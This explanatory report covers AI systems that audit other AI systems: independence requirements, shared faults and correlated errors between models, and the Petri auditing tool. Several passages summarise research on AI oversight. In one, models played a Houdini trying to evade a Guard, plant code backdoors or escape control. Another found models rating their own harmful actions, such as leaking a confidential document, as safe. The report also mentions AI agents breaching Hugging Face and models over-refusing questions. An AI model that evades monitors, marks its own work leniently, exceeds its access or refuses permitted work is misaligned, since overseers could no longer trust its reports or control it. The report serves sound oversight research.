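# Independent audit AI: building, separating and checking AI systems that audit other AI systems

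## What an audit AI is and why it is kept separate

An audit AI is an AI system that examines another AI system and reports on it. The system it examines is called the operational system, and is in everyday use for work such as granting loans, ranking job applicants or reading scans. The operator is the organisation that builds or runs the operational system. The auditor is the organisation or group of people that runs the audit AI and answers for its findings. "Auditor" never means the software here, because an audit AI can list suspect decisions but cannot lose a licence or face questions in court. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) makes the same division in its protocol for auditing AI agents, under which software may generate hypotheses and evidence, but the opinion comes from a named human with the authority to withhold it.

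*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the word "audit" to the Latin for a hearing and the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited accounts to their investors. It describes an audit, in the broadest sense, as an independent examination that ends in an opinion. An audit of AI compares a system's past or present behaviour with standards set beforehand. Governments have begun to ask for such audits at the largest AI developers. In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits.

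### Who does the auditing

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people and organisations in the field, sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the operator. The operator's own staff carry out first-party audits, and contractors carry out second-party audits. Third-party audits come from those with no contract with the operator, such as newspapers, university groups or regulators.

Staff auditors usually have the most access but publish the least of what they find. Amazon made headlines in 2018 when it abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, but operators seldom disclose such results. At the other extreme, ProPublica's journalists had no obligations to Northpointe, whose scores predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They showed that the scores wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white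 ones. Contractors fall in between, where it is less clear what counts as a third-party audit. The hiring company pymetrics let two researchers examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, then advertised the result as a "third-party audit". Other researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

By this classification, the external auditors of the six AI companies will be second parties, since each company hires its own. Even this degree of separation is uncommon in the literature. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents specified no auditor role. Two thirds of those audits were concepts or proposals, so the lack of external auditors partly reflects how young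 the field is.

The distinction between first-, second- and third-party audits concerns people and contracts. The same audit AI could be used in any of them, and its findings would deserve a different amount of trust in each.

### The AI Guardians

In 2016 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, proposed "AI Guardians", a class of AI systems dedicated solely to overseeing other AI systems. Their short essay *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* introduced the idea to computer scientists. *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) made the case to lawyers and proposed dividing AI into operational programs, which do the work, and oversight programs, which keep that work within the law.

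They thought people alone could not do the checking, for three reasons. Operational systems keep learning after launch, so their behavior may drift from what the programmers specified, and no person can follow the changes as they happen. The systems are also opaque, because the owner keeps the algorithm secret, the public lacks the skill to read it, or it is too large for even the people who wrote it to understand. Finally, the systems make many decisions on their own.

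*Keeping AI Legal* describes a hypothetical bank that is sued for refusing a disproportionate share of loan applications from African Americans. The bank responds that a program has made its loan decisions for three years, and that the bank told the program's makers to leave out race and any stand-in for race, such as zip code. The plaintiffs then produce African American applicants who were refused although their credit scores were as good as those of white applicants the bank accepted. The court now knows that harm occurred, but not whether the programmers used race on purpose or the program found a substitute for race in the data. The difference matters because the law punishes deliberate offences more harshly. The Etzionis argue that a human expert could not settle the question by reading the program, and that an AI system would be needed.

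There are several kinds of guardian. An interrogator investigates why something happened. It might find out why a fleet of drones keeps crashing, or whether a bank's program called in a cancer patient's loan based on illegally obtained medical records. An auditor reviews decisions for error or self-dealing, for example by checking whether financial planning software steers users towards products in which its developers have a stake. A monitor checks that a self-driving car does not learn to speed from the drivers around it. An enforcer acts on violations. If a military contractor ignores repeated warnings about its security, for example, the enforcer alerts the contractor's clients or suspends its clearance.

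Some of these reasons now hold better than others. If an operator freezes each version of its model and stores the inputs, the auditor has a fixed object to examine, which removes much of the first difficulty. Opacity and volume are still problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a more modest reason for automating audit procedures wherever feasible, which is that automation makes them consistent from one audit to the next and allows continuous monitoring as systems change. The Etzionis also don't explain how an interrogator program could tell a deliberate use of race from a learned one, and the evidence of intent in such a case would probably lie in emails and specifications as much as in the model.

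In 2019, Oren Etzioni returned to the subject with an idea that was less ambitious than the interrogator but much more attainable. *High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited*, which he wrote with Li, proposes that a neutral third party send an AI system hypothetical cases, real or synthetic, and observe how its answers change. For example, the auditor could test what happens if loan applicants live in a historically minority neighbourhood. The auditor doesn't need to see the system's internals, so the maker keeps its trade secrets. Etzioni and Li consider this a far better check on bias than explanations that the maker controls. For the bank in the lawsuit, such an audit could show that a change of address turns an approval into a refusal, but not who, if anyone, intended that.

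### Does a guardian have to be cleverer?

The Etzionis thought a guardian needs only enough ability that the system it oversees cannot outwit it. They compare it to a house's circuit breaker, which works reliably though it is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. But *Keeping AI Legal* adds that guardians will have to improve as operational systems do.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well weaker language models can oversee stronger ones. Models played four games in which a Guard faced a "Houdini" instructed to get past it. The Guard played the party game Mafia, judged a debate, looked for backdoors the Houdini had hidden in computer code, or tried to stop a fictional AI from escaping its company. The researchers rated each model's general ability on the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means winning about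 ten times in eleven. They then used curves fitted to the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of the first Guard, allowing for intermediate Guards where these helped. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, so the exact percentages are dated, but the differences between games show that a weaker checker's success depends heavily on the task.

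Nobody has told a credit model to deceive an examiner, and the examiner can pick a narrow question, such as whether decisions change with the applicant's address. That test is nearly as simple as a circuit breaker, which works because it responds to one quantity, the current. The analogy is weakest for capable agents that might act differently when they detect a test.

The Etzionis argued that humans should have the final say over both operational and oversight systems, and that both should have an off switch. They conceded in *Keeping AI Legal* that they had "no new answer" to the old question of who guards the guardians. An off switch is little use to someone who cannot tell whether the audit AI is working, so an auditor also has to test it on faults the auditor already knows about.

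### The case for separation

Suppose the team that builds a credit model assumes that an applicant's postcode is unrelated to race, and then writes the tests. No test will vary the postcode, so the audit will find no problem. Shared data can have the same effect. A checker trained on the lender's past decisions also learns from the mistakes in them, and will tend to treat a wrongful refusal as normal. In *AI auditing AI*, a commentary for public officials, Shark warns that two models with similar training data may replicate a bias instead of uncovering it, and lists this among the main risks of using AI to audit AI.

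Shared assumptions and data lead a checker to miss faults, while a shared interest leads it to excuse them. A team with a launch date to meet, for example, may see a fault and decide that it is minor. An auditor built on a different model can still depend on the same funder as the system it audits, and outside funding doesn't change the data it was trained on. An audit therefore needs technical, managerial and financial independence, and any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

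A program can favor its own work without having motives, although the Etzionis believed that software's lack of motives gave it an advantage over people here. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to rate how risky or how correct actions were, such as code patches and the handling of emails. Each action appeared either in the model's own part of the conversation, as something it had just done, or in a new conversation, as material from the user. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own.

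The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. On code patches with known results, the model's ratings separated working patches from failing ones with a score of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its patch one turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it did both in the same turn, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In another test, models became five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a malicious instruction in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own previous step. Giving the models more room to reason did not reliably help.

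This is good evidence against letting a system mark its own work in the same conversation. It is weaker evidence for a separate auditor, because opening a new conversation removes much of the problem and requires no second vendor or organisation. Models also do not consistently favour their own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable premium for a model's own text. It cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which 20 models judged pairs of equal quality; eight leaned towards their own output and nine leaned against it. There is somewhat better evidence that models favour text from their own model family. In another experiment the paper cites, judges scored such text 3.4 to 8.4 points higher even when their own output was excluded. It is safer to base the argument for separation on faults that both systems miss, and an auditor can measure how often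 that happens.

Separation also has drawbacks. Outside auditors know the system less well than the people who built it, and Mökander notes that audits work best when the two sides cooperate, even though the auditor must remain operationally independent.

### Audit and control

An audit examines and reports, while a control stops or changes an action before it takes effect. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, which includes auditing, by timing and purpose. Control is applied before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or as part of management and policy, mostly to detect faults, repair them and change incentives. They also count attack exercises before launch as oversight, because these exercises can find a weakness but not fix it.

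A lender's rule that blocks any loan above a certain multiple of income is a control, and a review of last quarter's refusals is an audit. Two of the Etzionis' guardians are at least partly controls, because the monitor keeps the car within the law as it drives and the enforcer can suspend a clearance. The line between control and audit depends partly on what one counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector, which a manager can describe either as a machine under inspection or as one system that includes the inspector.

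An audit AI that can block loans helps decide who gets credit, so its mistakes become lending mistakes, and someone else has to audit it together with the lending system. An audit AI without that power avoids this problem, but its findings have no effect until the operator or a regulator acts on them.

### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender, the operator, has an operational system that approves or refuses 1,000,000 loan applications a year, or about 2,700 a day. An audit of the system is first-party if the lender's own risk department runs the audit AI, second-party if the lender hires a firm to run it, and third-party if a newspaper or regulator runs it without a contract. The operational system holds no credentials and uses no tools, so it is not the kind of agent Ghanem and Al-Bander designed their protocol for, although the audit AI may well be one.

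People could reread all of these decisions, but at a hypothetical ten minutes per file, one year's applications would take about 167,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly a hundred people. Finding patterns across the files is harder than reading them. A reviewer who reads the files one at a time may find every refusal defensible and never notice that applicants from one district do worse than similar applicants elsewhere. Noticing this requires comparing thousands of files, or thousands of test applications that differ in a single detail, and software is well suited to both.

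*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists audit targets ranging from data pipelines and service reliability to legal compliance and large-scale social effects. In an audit of the lender, three examinations bear most directly on the lending decisions. Reconstruction uses stored records to work out how the system reached a single decision, such as the refusal of one applicant in March. A bias search checks many decisions for differences between groups of applicants that their ability to repay does not explain. An attack feeds the system inputs designed to make it fail, such as an application adjusted field by field until the system approves a loan it should refuse.

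## Deciding what the audit AI may share with the system it checks

Builders of spacecraft and submarine software faced this question long before anyone audited AI. One team writes the code and another checks it, a practice engineers call independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification tests whether the software matches its specification, and validation tests whether it does what its users need. The main standard for this work, from the engineering association IEEE (2005), defines three kinds of independence: technical, managerial and financial. A later edition, IEEE (2025), has replaced that text, but NASA's *IV&V Overview* still uses these categories and credits them to IEEE.

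### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in developing the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools, because people close to a solution overlook subtle errors in it. In an AI audit, a model does much of the checkers' work, so the requirement must cover the model as well as the staff. An audit AI adapted from the lender's own model would not meet it, even if the people who adapted it had no part in developing the lender's model.

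Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from the developers decides what to examine, how and when, and which problems to pursue. It sends its findings to the developers and their management at the same time, without the developers' approval. With an audit AI, much of this authority belongs to whoever writes its instructions, picks its version and can switch it off. If the lender could add a line telling the audit AI to skip small loans, the audit would lack managerial independence no matter who made the model.

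Financial independence means that an organisation other than the developers' controls the checking budget, so that nobody can cripple the work by diverting its money. An audit AI's budget includes computing. An auditor who can run only 1,000 test applications instead of 100,000 (both figures are invented) will miss small differences between groups of applicants.

The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a review of the Space Shuttle's software, describes a safety office that had managerial but not financial independence. The office reported to the director of the Johnson Space Center, not to the Shuttle programme, but got part of its money from the programme. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is a comparable case in AI. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the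 funder Coefficient Giving, whose next $40 billion a year depends on two AI stock market listings, as Stan reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

IEEE grades five common arrangements by how much of each kind they preserve. The last column applies them to the hypothetical lender.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
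| Classical | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous | A regulator hires and directs an outside firm |
| Modified | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous | An outside firm with a protected budget reports to the executive who runs the lending system |
| Integrated | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous | An outside firm with its own budget and managers works beside the developers every day |
| Internal | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | The lender's risk department runs the audit AI |
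| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Staff of the development department check that colleagues follow procedure |

Moving up the table adds delay. The US Air Force told the Shuttle committee that the further a checking team is from the developers, the longer its findings take to reach them.

### What the two systems can share

A base model is the general model that developers adapt into a product. If the lending system and the audit AI share a base model, both may keep a mistaken association it learned, such as one between a certain style of payslip and fraud. Some evidence suggests that models from the same developer share tendencies. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) gave 18 models from six developers short passages with a blank to fill. The options ranged from sound conduct to a defined failing, such as undue deference to authority. Across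 14 such failings, the five developers with complete results ranked in a fairly consistent order, with Anthropic first or second on 13 and Meta last on ten.

But models from the same developer differed from one another about as much as the developers' averages did, and one small model accounted for much of Meta's position. The averages also don't show whether two models fail on the same cases, which an auditor needs to know. Sharing a developer is therefore a reason to check two models for common faults, but models from different developers may have common faults too. Switching developers requires a second contract and more work on the audit AI's instructions, and the new model may be weaker.

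An audit AI trained on the same data as the system it checks can miss the same faults, because the data doesn't reveal them. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Two systems trained on its records would have no examples of refused applicants who would have repaid, so both might rate such people as bad risks. The auditor still has to examine the lender's records, but should not train the audit AI on them. Credit bureau files can show whether some refused applicants repaid other lenders, though the auditor has to buy the files and needs a legal basis for holding them.

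Shared data is harder to notice when it was generated by a common model. The lender might have filled gaps in its records with synthetic applicants from the same commercial language model that the auditor uses to write test applicants. If that model seldom generates seasonal workers, they will be scarce in both the training data and the tests. The auditor can avoid this by taking real applications and changing one detail at a time, but it must then handle personal data. It is much harder to find out whether two commercial models learned from the output of a third.

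The auditor has to see the written specification to verify the system against it. But if the specification is the only standard, the audit AI will approve any decision that follows a mistaken rule, such as one that treats postcode as neutral. Validation needs a second standard, which the auditor derives from lending law and from what applicants are owed. Writing that standard takes legal work, and the lender may dispute the result.

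Developers who move from the lender to the auditor bring their assumptions with them and may be reluctant to criticise their own design. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction, but these shrink an already small pool of experts. Coding assistants raise the same concern. If one AI model wrote both the lending software and the auditor's tests, they share a developer even though no person worked on both.

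IEEE says checkers should have their own test tools. They may share compilers and similar support software, or a simulation that would cost too much to rebuild, if they first test the shared tool for errors that could mask errors in the product. Off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use need no such test, though checkers should still verify the input data. At the lender, the main concern is the script that turns raw applications into the model's numeric inputs. If it records some monthly incomes as yearly ones, those applicants will look very poor to an audit AI that uses the same script, and it will agree with the refusals. The auditor can catch this without rewriting the script, by running a few dozen applications with known values through it.

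A judge model scores the outputs that an audit has collected. It may be lenient if it comes from the same family as the audited model, and it may accept the audit AI's misreadings if it comes from the same family as the audit AI. Any judge can also make mistakes. When OpenAI (2025) tried to get Anthropic's models past their safeguards, the models matched OpenAI's o3 in one scenario after researchers accounted for the automatic grader's errors. Replacing a judge makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, so the auditor has to rescore the earlier outputs. Approvals and refusals need no judge because the system's answer is already a yes or no.

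Finally, the two systems can share hosting. If the audit AI runs on the lender's servers, the lender's staff may be able to see which applications are tests, change the audit AI's version or lose its logs, and one outage can stop both systems. Separate hosting requires a secure place to hold applicants' data and permission to move it there. Separate hosting alone won't disguise the test applications, because they still have to reach the lender's system.

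### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source tool for testing language models, in October 2025. An auditor model converses with the target model in simulated situations, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it too. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, to keep Petri independent of any AI lab. IT Brief New Zealand reported that many developers, regulators and researchers think trust in test results depends partly on whether the methods are independent of the labs that build the systems.

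The transfer gave the tool itself more managerial independence. Meridian now controls the official version, including its scenarios and scoring method, so Anthropic could no longer remove a scenario from it just because a Claude model did badly. But when Anthropic runs Petri on its own unreleased model, Anthropic still chooses the scenarios and decides what to publish, so that audit has no more managerial independence than before.

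The transfer to Meridian Labs did little to make Petri technically independent of Anthropic. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* credits Anthropic's alignment team with the original work and lists over 170 built-in scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) had added 70 scenarios four months before the transfer, so Anthropic's ideas about what can go wrong probably still shape much of the library.

The auditor and judge models can also still come from an audited company. In the example in the old documentation, safety-research's *Core Concepts*, Claude Sonnet 4 audits Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Meridian's main example targets an OpenAI model but still uses Claude models as the auditor and the judge. Another example, in Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to judge six targets, including Claude Opus 4.6 itself.

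The Claude models in these examples are optional. According to safety-research's *Overview*, Petri accepts any model compatible with Inspect, the testing framework it runs on. Version 3 also made it easier to modify the auditor and target separately. Users can therefore replace the Claude models by changing a line or two, but anyone who copies the examples unchanged will get an auditor and a judge from a company that itself needs auditing.

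On financial independence, Anthropic's announcement does not discuss who pays for Petri's upkeep. Anyone who audits with Claude models through Anthropic's paid service pays Anthropic for each audit. Meridian Labs warns that model providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, so an audited company could halt an audit unintentionally.

### Capability against independence

An auditor could avoid all this by not using models from any company that needs auditing, but those companies have the most capable models. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, are some months behind.

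How much the auditor's strength matters depends on the job. Meridian Labs says a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits. It also advises using the strongest judge available, because a weaker judge's noisy scores can hide real differences between targets. The documentation of another tool, *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, advises against automatically choosing the strongest auditor, because one that is too strong can push even safe models' scores to the bottom of the scale and erase the differences the test is meant to measure.

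Both can be right, because Petri is mainly for discovering faults and the other tool produces a score for comparing models. An auditor looking for unknown faults in a capable agent has good reason to want the strongest model. A model from last year, or even a spreadsheet, is enough to check whether an address changes a loan decision.

In the summer of 2025, the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. On OpenAI's questions designed to expose made-up answers, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.

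When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it found o3 and o4-mini broadly in line with its own models but was concerned about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) lists o4-mini among the models that were more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic used automated auditing agents in this work, and Petri grew out of them, as *Petri an open source auditing tool to accelerate AI safety* explains.

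The exchange gave each company tests that it had not designed. OpenAI found it useful that Anthropic's tests covered less conventional subjects, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". But a company's tests also reflect its experience with its own models. For one evaluation, OpenAI replayed conversations that human testers had developed to make particular OpenAI models break their instructions. The Claude models did very well, better than o3, but they may have weaknesses that those conversations did not test for. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions.

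A company that audits a competitor's models also has conflicting incentives. It gains if the competitor looks unsafe, but in a two-way exchange it has a reason to be gentle, because the competitor is about to publish findings about it too. There is no sign that either incentive skewed the findings in 2025. Still, I would trust a rival's specific, repeatable finding of a fault more than its overall verdict.

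An auditor can run an open-weight model on its own machines, keep one version for years and inspect its internals, and no company can cut off access. This gives the auditor more control than any commercial service. But the model may still make the same mistakes as the audited system, since it may have learned from the same public data or from text that the system's developer generated.

A small model trained only to estimate repayment from credit bureau records could share almost nothing with the lender's system. It would be cheap to run and fairly easy to test. However, it would find only the kind of fault it was built to find, and someone would have to pay for its data.

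Bosnjakovic cautions that combining models from different companies is not an established way to make them catch each other's mistakes. He cites an experiment by Li, Gao and Wang in which a chain of two different models still amplified bias, at a rate between those of chains built from either model alone. In a chain, each model works from the previous one's output and can inherit its errors. Models that examine the same case separately might do better, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would. An auditor that uses several models should send any case they disagree on to a person, because in a majority vote two models with the same flaw could overrule the one that is right.

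### How the lender's auditor might choose

The right amount of separation depends on how much harm a fault could do. NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent checking only for certain categories of project. IEEE sets four levels based on both how serious an error's consequences would be and how likely the conditions that produce it are. If biased lending counts as a major financial or social loss, and the conditions that produce it are at least probable, the lender's system falls at level 3 or 4. IEEE considers the modified arrangement appropriate for level 3, while regulations and standards generally require the classical one at level 4. So the lender should at least hire an outside firm with a protected budget, and preferably one that doesn't report to the executive in charge of the lending system.

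Suppose the lender's system uses a commercial language model to read applicants' documents and a statistical model, trained on past loans, to make the decision. The auditor can write ordinary statistical code to compare groups of applicants and test the effect of changing their addresses. This code uses no base model, so it can't share one with the lender's system. The auditor could reread payslips and bank statements with an open-weight model from a different developer, run on its own machines. That model may be some months behind commercial ones, but this matters little for reading a payslip. The applicants' data stays with the auditor, and the same version of the model will be available next year.

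For attacks on the system, the auditor has more reason to pay for the strongest model from a competitor of the lender's supplier, because a weak attacker's failure to find faults is poor evidence that none exist. This model should see only made-up applicants, so that no personal data goes to another company. If the auditor designs each application to break a clear lending rule, any approval is a fault, and the auditor doesn't need a judge model to identify it. To examine the letters that explain refusals, the auditor could use a judge model from a third developer and have people read a sample.

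The auditor can accept the lender's specification as evidence and use its conversion script after testing it. It should not use the lender's developers, train on its loan records or run the audit AI on its servers. Before signing a contract for the document reader, the auditor should test both that model and the lender's on the same few hundred files with known answers. A candidate that misreads the same files as the lender's model is a poor choice, even if it comes from a different company and makes fewer mistakes overall.

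## Measuring whether the two systems make the same mistakes

Two systems can come from different companies, learn from different data and still be wrong about the same applicants. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. The calculations behind the method assumed that the versions fail independently, meaning that a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely.

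### Why separate programs fail together

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification for an anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted each program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the programs on one million new cases and compared their answers with those of an older program that had already passed several million tests.

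Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. At these rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the common faults involved programs from both universities. Several students had made the same mistake on their own. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made.

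The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for every program. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing the work. A later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using several versions together is more reliable than using one, but no agreement on how much more.

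In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain that independently written programs can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on a particular input. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². The joint failure rate over all inputs is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the failures of independently written programs are almost always correlated.

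Suppose 90% of loan applications are easy, and 1% of possible systems get each of these wrong. The other 10% are hard, and 41% of possible systems get each of these wrong. An average system is then wrong on 5% of applications. If errors were independent, two systems would both be wrong on 0.25% of applications. Instead, they are both wrong on about 1.7%, nearly seven times as many, even though they share no code or data.

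Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, pointed out that this assumes both teams find the same inputs hard, which may not be true if the teams deliberately use different methods. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between how hard an input is for one method and how hard it is for the other, which can be negative. In the example, if a different tenth of applications were hard for the second system, both systems would be wrong on only 0.09% of applications, less than if their errors were independent.

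An experiment on railway signalling software shows both outcomes. It is closer to an audit because it concerns ways of finding faults in a finished program. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) analysed data from 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested how it behaved. Each student examined two programs, each with eight planted faults. The researchers recorded how many students missed each fault and used these counts to calculate how many faults different pairs of students would miss.

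| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

On both programs, a tester paired with a code reader did better than two testers or two code readers, even though code readers were better than testers on average. On program 2, the mixed pair also did better than it would have if the two students' misses were independent. Testers missed one fault in that program 94% of the time and code readers missed it 15% of the time, while another fault was missed by 28% of testers and 81% of code readers.

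### The rate of false agreement

The same reasoning gives the number of mistakes that an audit AI will miss. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied two models that each judge whether claims are true. At the lender, a claim might be that an applicant's payslips show enough income to qualify. Of the false claims, the operational system accepts a share p₁ and the audit AI accepts a share p₂. False agreement, FA, is the share that both accept, so the audit AI does not flag these mistakes.

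To derive FA, score each system 1 on a false claim it accepts and 0 on one it rejects. The covariance of the two scores is the share of claims on which both are 1, minus the product of the two averages, or FA − p₁p₂. The error correlation, ρ, is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

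FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Suppose that 100,000 of the lender's applicants in a year earn too little to qualify. The operational system wrongly accepts the income of 5% of them, or 5,000 people. The audit AI, working alone, would wrongly accept 10%. These figures are invented.

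| Error correlation (ρ) | False agreement | Mistakes the audit AI misses | Share of mistakes exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 500 | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 2,200 | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 2,850 | 43% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 5,000 | 0% |

The correlation can't exceed 0.69 at these error rates, because at that value the audit AI already makes every mistake the system makes. The value 0.26 is the average Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from different families, and 0.36 is their average for pairs from the same family. The hard and easy applications in the earlier example would produce a correlation of about 0.30, so two systems can have a correlation of this size without an obvious link such as a shared base model.

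An auditor can also reduce false agreement by making the audit AI more accurate. If its error rate fell from 10% to 5% while ρ stayed at 0.36, the share of mistakes exposed would rise from 43% to 61%, a slightly larger gain than from lowering ρ to 0.26. But ρ may rise as accuracy improves, because more accurate language models tend to make more similar errors.

### How similar language models' errors are

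Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another 12,032. When both models in a pair got a question in the first set wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

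Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An auditor who chose one of these models to check the other because they came from different companies would have had almost no protection on those questions.

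This measure doesn't help when the decision is simply to approve or refuse, because two systems that are both wrong always give the same answer. The auditor instead needs to know how often both are wrong, which ρ captures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

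Gorbett and colleagues tested how much it helps to pair models from different families. They used 15 open-weight models from five families, and five sets of true and false claims. They recorded the probability each model gave to the answer "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The results on model families come from two kinds of probe.

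With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the other, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is partly explained by two families that had only one model each, both less accurate than average. Without them, changing families lowered false agreement by about one percentage point with the first probe and not at all with the second. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an auditor's choice of models matters far more than whether they belong to the same family.

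Correlation still matters for the lender, despite these figures. The probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, so chance alone would have produced about half of their false agreement. The lender's systems make fewer errors, and at ρ = 0.36 correlation accounts for more than four fifths of their false agreement. Lowering ρ to 0.26 would prevent nearly a quarter of the missed mistakes, provided the new model is as accurate as the old one.

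Access to a model's internals did not make errors more independent either. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the text answers so that they were "Yes" as often as those of the first kind of probe, false agreement was 13.3% for text and 9.1% for probes. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, and their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers. The comparison also favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples.

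### Contradictory claims

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that knowledge, using pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true. One pair consists of the claim that sixty-one is less than seventy-two and the claim that it is greater. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both, an auditor can tell that they share an error without checking which number is larger.

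The share of pairs on which this happens is a minimum for false agreement, which the researchers call the consistency floor. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of the ten they also both accept the true claim, so the floor is 6% while false agreement is 10%. The floor doesn't count the other four errors. For example, if both models say that sixty-one is larger and deny that it is smaller, their answers are consistent, and nobody can distinguish them from two correct models without knowing the truth.

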